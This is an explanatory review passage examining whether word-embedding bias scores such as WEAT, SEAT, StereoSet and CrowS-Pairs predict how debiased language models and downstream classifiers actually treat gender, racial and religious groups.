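*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compares five debiasing methods on SEAT and on two benchmarks based on word probabilities, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. StereoSet offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless word to complete a sentence, and records how often the model gives the stereotyped word a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one. On both benchmarks, a score of 50% means no preference.

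The methods work in different ways:

- Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model further on text with words such as "he" and "she" swapped.
- Dropout also trains it further, while switching off more of its connections at random.
- SentenceDebias applies projection to sentence vectors.
- Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a classifier to detect gender, removes the directions it used, and repeats.
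- Self-Debias changes only the probabilities of the model's output.

The table gives the results for gender. The SEAT column is the average size of six effects, ignoring their signs.

| | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 60.28% | 57.25% |
| + CDA | 0.722 | 59.61% | 56.11% |
| + Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66% | 55.34% |
| + INLP | 0.204 | 57.25% | 51.15% |
| + SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.37% | 52.29% |
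| + Self-Debias | – | 59.34% | 52.29% |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 62.65% | 56.87% |
| + CDA | 0.480 | 64.02% | 56.87% |
| + Dropout | 0.476 | 63.35% | 57.63% |
| + INLP | 0.119 | 60.17% | 53.44% |
| + SentenceDebias | 0.251 | 56.05% | 56.11% |
| + Self-Debias | – | 60.84% | 56.11% |

GPT-2 looks far less biased than BERT on SEAT, where none of its six effects was significant. But on StereoSet, it chose the stereotyped word slightly more often than BERT did. Meade and colleagues take SEAT's failure to detect bias in GPT-2 as a reason to doubt the test. Results from larger models support their doubt. Yifei and colleagues found average effects of 0.812 in GPT-2 Large and 0.940 in GPT-J, a similar model from another developer, and most of the individual effects were significant.

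The benchmarks can also give conflicting results about whether debiasing worked. SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's SEAT score but brought its StereoSet score closer to 50%. Self-Debias doesn't alter the vectors, so SEAT can't measure its effect. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* reports exactly the same SEAT scores for Self-Debias as for untreated BERT, although Meade and colleagues found that it improved BERT on both other benchmarks.

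StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also have limitations. A model that chose words at random would score a perfect 50%, so damaging a model can make it look fairer. SentenceDebias raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 30 to 65. CrowS-Pairs has only about 260 pairs on gender, so each score has a standard error of about three percentage points. BERT's improvement with CDA amounts to three pairs. Meade and colleagues warn that both benchmarks, like SEAT, can show that a model is biased but not that it is unbiased.

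Later studies found similar conflicts. *MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) trained BERT on pairs of sentences with the genders swapped. This improved the StereoSet score from 60.28% to 56.92% and the CrowS-Pairs score from 57.25% to 50.76%, where 50% is ideal, but the average SEAT score rose from 0.354 to 0.499. The paper also reimplemented FairFil, an earlier method that had scored well on SEAT. FairFil's StereoSet score was close to ideal at 50.93%, but it preferred a meaningful word to a meaningless one only 44.85% of the time, which is worse than chance. In *RobustDebias*, changing the mix of training sentences raised the SEAT gender score of a debiased ALBERT model from 0.38 to 0.67, while its overall StereoSet score stayed at about 56%.

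### Reductions from scores that were not significant

Averaging absolute effect sizes is also a problem because the result is above zero even when there is no association. If d varies around zero with standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is about 0.8σ. This average is about 0.4 with eight independent words per list, and about 0.14 if each word appears in eight sentences and all the sentences are independent. The true figure for SEAT's gender tests is probably between the two.

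INLP's average of 0.204 for BERT is within that range. Of the six effects behind it, three are positive and three are negative, and none is significant. BERT started with four significant effects, so INLP clearly changed something. The 2026 comparison ranks its own method first, with 0.183 against INLP's 0.204, but that difference could easily be noise.

Some researchers report reducing GPT-2's score even though the original score was already at noise level. Yifei and colleagues write that their method lowered the model's average from 0.285 to 0.095, but none of the six original effects was significant. The original score also differs between studies. Meade and colleagues' average for untreated GPT-2 was 0.113, and from that baseline the improvement would be only 0.018. On the test for names and careers, the untreated model's effect sizes in the two studies were −0.510 and 0.138.

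*GRADIEND* (2025) shows the uncertainty by resampling the test data. GPT-2's effect size was 0.27 ± 0.61 for names and careers and averaged 0.24 ± 0.29 over the six tests. CDA averaged 0.31 ± 0.29, and the paper's own three methods averaged between 0.25 and 0.33, so none of these differences is clear.

Yarrabelly and colleagues argue that when a debiased model's SEAT results are not significant, they can't conclusively show that bias is present or that it has fallen. They are right that such results can't establish the presence of bias, but researchers can test for a fall directly by resampling the words and calculating the difference between the old and new scores each time. Checking whether each score is significant doesn't show how much the effect changed, because an effect can lose significance after barely changing or stay significant after falling a lot.

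### Recoverable gender information and harm

Finding gender information in debiased vectors doesn't show that the vectors are harmful. A vector for "breastfeeding" with no gender information would have lost part of the word's meaning. Yifei and colleagues caution that removing signals of race or gender can make a model useless for studying those subjects, and that people sometimes want to see the bias in a text.

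Gonen and Goldberg worry mainly about what a system could learn from such information. A program trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men may learn to favour some male-leaning words, even if it never sees a word such as "he", and then extend that preference to other words with similar vectors. Their classifier shows that this is possible, because it learned from 1,000 words and generalised to 4,000 more. But they trained it specifically to find gender, and a program trained for another task may not use the same information.

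If a classifier failed to recover gender from the vectors, that would be more reassuring than a WEAT score near zero, because the classifier can use any pattern that separates thousands of words by gender, while WEAT checks one direction with a few short lists. The result would still need a positive control, which Gonen and Goldberg's classifier has because it was over 98% accurate on the vectors before debiasing.

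## Whether the scores predict what a system does

A low score does not guarantee that a set of vectors will lead to fair behaviour in every application. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) write in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* that finding little or no bias can be "a useful green light" for using a set of vectors, but that the application determines which biases matter. They were describing an algorithm that generates many WEATs, not a single test with hand-picked words.

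The algorithm sorts first names into 12 groups by the closeness of their vectors, and sorts 30,000 common words into 64 topics, such as food and occupations. In each topic, it picks the three words most associated with each group of names. To test for significance, it randomly rotates the names' vectors 10,000 times, which keeps the names' positions relative to each other but scrambles their relation to the other words. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, it found 235 significant associations, including one between a largely Hispanic group of names and "illegal immigrant".

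Finding nothing with this search would be better evidence than low scores on the ten original tests, because the search isn't limited to stereotypes that a researcher thought of. It can still miss groups whose names don't cluster together. Swinger and colleagues found no distinct Asian American group among first names, although they did find one among surnames. When they ran the search on the debiased vectors from Bolukbasi and colleagues, they found far fewer associations for the most gendered groups of names, even though those vectors still cluster by gender.

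Even a thorough search of the vectors doesn't show how a system built on them will treat people. Researchers call measures of the vectors intrinsic, and measures of how a finished system treats different groups extrinsic. Several studies have compared the two.

### Making vectors more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT, but they knew of no research confirming that lower scores make applications fairer. To test whether they do, they trained word2vec and fastText vectors, increased or reduced the vectors' bias, and built a new system on each version. They compared the WEAT effect sizes with the systems' errors.

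Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues changed the bias in two ways. Dataset balancing removes sentences from the training text. Removing ones like "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces gender bias, and removing ones like "He was a talented housekeeper" increases it. Attract-Repel adjusts the word vectors after training. It can push "she" away from "housekeeper" and pull it towards "analyst", or do the reverse. The researchers avoided projection because it leaves words in their old clusters, so they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing how applications behave.

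One application was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a system that relies on stereotypes may choose the nurse. The bias measure was the difference in performance between sentences that match job stereotypes and sentences that reverse them.

The other application was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. Here the bias measures are gaps in precision, the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful tweets that the filter catches. Suppose a filter flags 100 tweets aimed at women, of which 80 are hateful, and misses 20 other hateful ones. Its precision and recall are both 0.80. For tweets aimed at men, it also flags 100, of which 90 are hateful, but misses 60. Its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 0.60. This filter wrongly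 censors more tweets aimed at women but lets through more abuse of men, so one number can't describe its bias. (The appendix defines the precision measure with a formula for false-positive rates, which is a different quantity, but the results refer to precision.)

The table shows how the WEAT scores correlated with these gaps.

| Task | Vectors | Precision gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | word2vec | Moderate positive | Moderate positive |
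| | fastText | None | None |
| English hate speech, gender | Both | None | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | word2vec | None | None |
| | fastText | Moderate negative | None |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | word2vec | Negative in some conditions | None |
| | fastText | None | Positive with dataset balancing only |

The overall result for recall in English hate speech detection obscures two opposite trends. WEAT scores correlated positively with the recall gap among vectors altered with Attract-Repel and negatively among those altered by dataset balancing. Lowering the WEAT score could therefore narrow or widen the gap, depending on the method used.

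The gap in precision also depended on the embedding algorithm. With unmodified fastText vectors, the English filter's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that WEAT should not be used to measure progress in debiasing, though they still consider it a good way to describe bias in human texts. Their Spanish results are the weakest part of their evidence because, even with corrected word lists, there were fewer data points than in English and the scores bunched together, which makes a correlation harder to find.

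### Matching the word lists to the task

The correlations may also be missing because the tests and the tasks concerned different stereotypes. WEAT's mathematics test is about school subjects, whereas the coreference sentences are about jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the task data. For coreference, they used the stereotyped jobs in the test sentences, with "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose by hand from words that were unusually common in hateful tweets or in tweets associated with each group. They added a comparison between tweets that sounded white and tweets that sounded African American.

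The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT effect sizes and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall. Katô and Miyao used 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias.

| Task | Standard WEAT lists | Lists from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

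For coreference, the correlation rose from almost none to very strong when the WEAT lists used the jobs in the test sentences. But the vectors also differed, because Katô and Miyao altered them using an expanded version of whichever lists they were going to measure with. In the left-hand column, they had changed associations with words for careers, mathematics and the arts, and in the right-hand column, associations with the jobs in the test sentences. The correlations of about 0.9 show that changing a job's association with "he" and "she" changes both the WEAT score and the coreference system. They don't show how well WEAT would rank ordinary vectors, whose associations probably differ much less.

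Even when WEAT scores correlate strongly with a system's bias, a score of zero doesn't show that the system is unbiased. When WEAT was zero with the matched lists, the coreference system's F1 was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on reversed ones. One likely reason is that the system also learns from its own training text, which may contain the same stereotypes. Katô and Miyao warn that replacing the coreference test with WEAT could lead researchers to underestimate bias.

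Matching the words did little for hate speech. Katô and Miyao had expected clear correlations, with opposite signs for recall and precision. If words typical of African American English move closer to hateful words, a filter should flag more tweets in that dialect, including more hateful ones and more harmless ones. Recall would then rise and precision would fall. F1 could stay about the same, which is a reason not to rely on it alone. But the correlations were small. Katô and Miyao suggest, but could not confirm, that this is because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hate speech, whereas linking a pronoun to a job is very close to what WEAT measures.

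### Comparisons across pretrained models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, looked for correlations between intrinsic bias measures and bias in task behaviour across 19 pretrained models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Their intrinsic measures included CEAT, the WEAT variant that samples natural sentences. For both kinds of bias, they gave each social group a score and used the variance between groups as the model's bias.

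CEAT normally uses pleasant and unpleasant words, but most of the tasks concerned toxic language, so Cao and colleagues repeated the test with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words. The table gives the correlations before and after this change.

| Task measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in detecting toxic comments | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Errors in detecting hate speech | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
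| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

Matching the words raised eight of the nine correlations with toxicity and hate speech and left the other unchanged. For sentiment, the original pleasant and unpleasant words gave higher correlations for gender and race, as you would expect. The correlation of 0.91 is high, but it was the highest of many, and only 12 of the models could generate text.

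With so few models, a low correlation is weak evidence that two measures are unrelated. A correlation of zero across 19 models has a 95% interval of about −0.45 to 0.45. Many of the models are also different sizes of the same design, so they provide less information than 19 independent ones would. The variance also doesn't show which group is disadvantaged, so the two measures could appear to agree even if a model favours one group in its vectors and another in its output.

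Noise in the task measures weakens correlations further. For five test prompts, Cao and colleagues changed GPT-2's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its text is, from 0.5 to 1.0. The share of text with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. The general rule is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability here is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. If the true correlation were 0.8 and each measure had a reliability of 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.4.

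Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, also found only weak correlations between intrinsic bias scores and bias in tasks. They tested seven models and versions of those models debiased with three methods. Their intrinsic measures used word probabilities instead of cosines, so the problem isn't specific to WEAT. The tasks were predicting people's occupations from their biographies, judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers also found that debiased models gradually relearned social biases from the texts and labels used to train them for a task.

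*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) finds that intrinsic measures often disagree with each other and do not track unfair allocation in applications. However, Tan and Celis's version of SEAT, which uses the word's own vector, did seem to correlate with at least one kind of extrinsic bias. The paper recommends using this version alongside measures based on word probabilities, and still testing the application itself.

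### Bias learned after pretraining

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) asked where the bias in a finished system comes from. They trained RoBERTa to predict occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. To measure the pretrained model's bias, they used Kurita and colleagues' pronoun probabilities for occupations and the sentiment of predicted words for 50 identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim".

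At first, the pretrained model's bias seemed to carry over to classification. Across the 28 occupations, its pronoun bias correlated at 0.43 with the classifier's gap between biographies of men and women. For identity terms and toxic comments, the correlation was 0.59. These correlations compare occupations or identity terms within one model, whereas Cao et al. and Kaneko et al. compared different models.

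Steed and colleagues then changed the pretrained model and trained it again. SentenceDebias, the projection method, reduced the pronoun bias as intended, but the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". When they started from random weights instead of a pretrained model, the pattern of bias across occupations also stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93 with the original.

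This result counts against approving a system because of a low score, even if WEAT works perfectly. A model with random weights has learned no stereotypes, so a score near zero would be correct. The classifier built from it still favoured male surgeons, a bias it learned from the biographies.

A regression pointed to the same source. When the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was 10% higher, the classifier's success with women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A change in pronoun bias as large as debiasing produced for nurses corresponded to a difference of only 0.5%. For toxic comments, pretraining mattered somewhat more. Adding random noise to the model's word vectors modestly reduced the median bias but not the largest biases.

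When Steed and colleagues edited the task data to balance the number of men and women in each occupation, the pretrained model's classifier remained almost as biased as before. They point out that balancing the counts doesn't change how the biographies describe men and women.

### Evidence that bias does carry over

Other results suggest that changes made before the final round of training can last. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a two-stage method. Researchers first train a model on one or more tasks while penalising biased behaviour, then replace its final layer and train it on a new task without further debiasing. The paper reports that this can reduce bias on the new task, in experiments on hate speech, toxic comments, occupations and coreference. This is evidence that fairer behaviour can carry over, but it doesn't show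 that a lower WEAT or SEAT score does, because the first stage changes the model's behaviour on a task as well as the cosine similarities between its embeddings.

Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, studied CLIP models, which put images and text in the same vector space. They often found correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 between association scores and task performance. These correlations don't show that biased vectors lead to biased behaviour, because task performance doesn't measure how fairly a model treats people. But if better models tend to have stronger associations, a low score may come from a weaker model that represents everything less clearly, which is another reason to run positive controls.

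Vectors should predict behaviour best when a system makes its decisions by comparing them. A résumé search engine, for example, may rank applicants by the cosine between each résumé and a job description, with no further training. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites Wilson and Caliskan's audit of this kind of search, in which White-associated names were favoured in 85% of comparisons. WEAT also uses cosines, but between single words rather than whole documents. A developer could measure the search engine's behaviour directly by comparing cosines for real résumés that differ only in the name.

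### From many models to one low score

A single low score may still be informative even though the correlations are weak. A correlation across models describes how well one measure predicts another on average. Suppose both measures follow normal curves and a model's WEAT score is two standard deviations below average. The table shows what this would imply about the bias of the finished system, also in standard deviations.

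| Correlation | Expected bias of the system | Chance that it is more biased than average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 below average | 26% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 below average | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 below average | Less than 0.01% |

If the correlation between scores and behavior is 0.3, an unusually low score is some evidence that a system is less biased than average, but about one in four systems with such a score would be more biased than average. If the correlation is 0.9, almost none would be. Even then, a system that is less biased than average may not be fair, because the average system may be very biased.

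A weak correlation can also make a measure look worse than it is if the models tested are all alike. If a thermometer were tested only on patients with temperatures between 39.0 and 39.2 degrees, its readings would barely correlate with their actual temperatures, but a reading of 37 would still be good evidence that someone doesn't have a fever. Most of the pretrained models in these studies learned from ordinary text with the usual stereotypes, so they may differ too little in bias for a fair test. Katô and Miyao avoided this problem by creating vectors with a wide range of bias.

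In the experiment on occupations, lowering the pretrained model's score through debiasing barely changed the classifier's bias, even though the two were correlated. The correlation probably arises because the pretraining text and the task text contain the same stereotypes. Debiasing the pretrained model doesn't remove them from the task text, so the classifier can still learn them there.

### Recruitment tools, training data and chat models

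Researchers still use WEAT to support claims about behaviour. In September 2026, *Linguistic Triggers* reported on six chat models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, that rated otherwise identical male and female job candidates from 1 to 10. The candidates were rated for agentic (masculine) and communal (feminine) postings, which the paper also tested with WEAT. Women averaged 6.72 for agentic postings and 7.53 for communal ones, and men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. The difference between posting types was significant only for women. The paper calls this a penalty for women, but the larger gap between the sexes was on communal postings, where women scored 0.42 higher than men.

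The paper then cites the two embedding models' high WEAT scores as supporting evidence, but acknowledges that this evidence is indirect because the embedding models are not the chat models that rated the candidates. The WEAT scores also don't match the chat models' results well. The job titles alone had WEAT effect sizes of 1.42 and 1.45, but when the chat models were given only the titles, the type of language made no significant difference to their ratings of either sex. When the chat models played job seekers, the effect on women disappeared, with averages of 8.35 and 8.47. The same model can therefore behave differently in two tasks, and no single score for its vectors could predict both results.

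Other developers use WEAT to screen training text. The *BhashaKritika* project trained fastText vectors on its synthetic Hindi text and tested them for bias. For religion, the effect size was 1.43 in the original web documents and 1.14 in the textbook-style synthetic text based on them. The project concludes that its text is less biased than its sources. In a separate trial, replacing about 20 stereotyped examples for each target word with reversed ones lowered the effect size from 1.34 to 1.29.

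Measuring associations in text is close to WEAT's original purpose. But people screen training text to improve the model trained on it, and the project tested its trained models for ability, not bias. A change of 0.05 may also be just normal variation between training runs. The project treats a reversed score for translated text as a sign of mitigation, but a reversed score still indicates an association, in the opposite direction.

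Outsiders often can't run WEAT on commercial chat models, because the developers don't release the vectors. Bai and colleagues (2025) put the association test in the prompt instead. They give the model two names or group labels and a list of words, and have it choose one of the two for each word. If it keeps assigning office words to a man's name and home words to a woman's, this reveals an association without direct questions about men or women. They found widespread stereotypes in chat models that pass explicit bias tests, which resembles the gap between the attitudes people report and their IAT results.

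A prompted test measures behaviour, so it avoids the problems with cosines and uneven vector spaces. A score of zero would still be ambiguous, because chat models learn in training how to respond to sensitive questions. A model might give balanced answers when a prompt resembles a bias test, then behave differently when it ranks job applicants.

### What would justify trusting a bias measure

Researchers can't check a bias measure against models whose true bias is known, because no such models exist. Social scientists have the same problem with concepts such as intelligence and prejudice, so they collect several kinds of evidence. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2024) applies this approach to language technology and tests five of its own measures against eight criteria.

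| Criterion | What it requires | How Bommasani and Liang tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Sensible results in obvious cases | Strongly stereotyped jobs |
| Content validity | A formula that matches the definition of bias | Comparison of the two |
| Convergent validity | Agreement with credible measures of the same thing | Automatic word counts against human judgements |
| Predictive validity | Ability to predict related things | US employment figures for 104 occupations |
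| Hypothesis validity | Usefulness for answering scientific questions | Changes in bias when GPT-2 learns and generates text |
| Consequential validity | Good effects when people use it | Adoption by a major benchmark, with the effects still unknown |
| Agreement between annotators | Similar results from different people | Five researchers labelled 40 passages |
| Sensitivity | Stable results after small changes | Different word lists and formulas |

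Bias can be defined as the difference between the associations a measure finds and a stated reference, such as equal association with every group, current employment figures or the model's training text. WEAT doesn't let users choose the reference, because a score of zero always means equal association. A model whose associations exactly matched the share of women in each occupation would have no bias relative to employment figures but could have a high WEAT score.

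The criteria can expose faults that a single test might miss. An earlier measure by Manzini and colleagues in effect adds a word's cosines with "man" and "woman" instead of subtracting them. It therefore fails on content validity, and its scores correlated either negatively or not at all with employment. Bommasani and Liang tested debiasing methods in eight cases. Bias fell in every case on the measure the method targeted, but in seven it rose on Bommasani and Liang's own measure.

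Their results for GPT-2 show that behaviour can be misleading too. Its vectors were more gender-biased than its training text, but the text it generated was slightly less biased. They argue that bias can stay dormant in a model's vectors and emerge after further training. If so, neither testing a model's output nor testing its vectors is enough to clear it for every later use.

Predictive validity matters most when a small score is used to approve a system, but it depends on what the measure is supposed to predict. Scores from WEAT's companion method correlated closely with employment figures, while WEAT scores had almost no correlation with errors in detecting hate speech. Bommasani and Liang found that their measures passed the employment test, but they leave the question of whether the measures predict bias in applications to future research. They also advise caution in using the measures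 on systems with serious consequences.

A developer who wanted to approve a system because of a low score would need to show that the score predicts how that system treats different groups. That would mean building the system with several sets of vectors, measuring how each version treats each group, and checking that low scores go with small gaps. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that this may take as much work as testing the application directly, and that it requires the same data.
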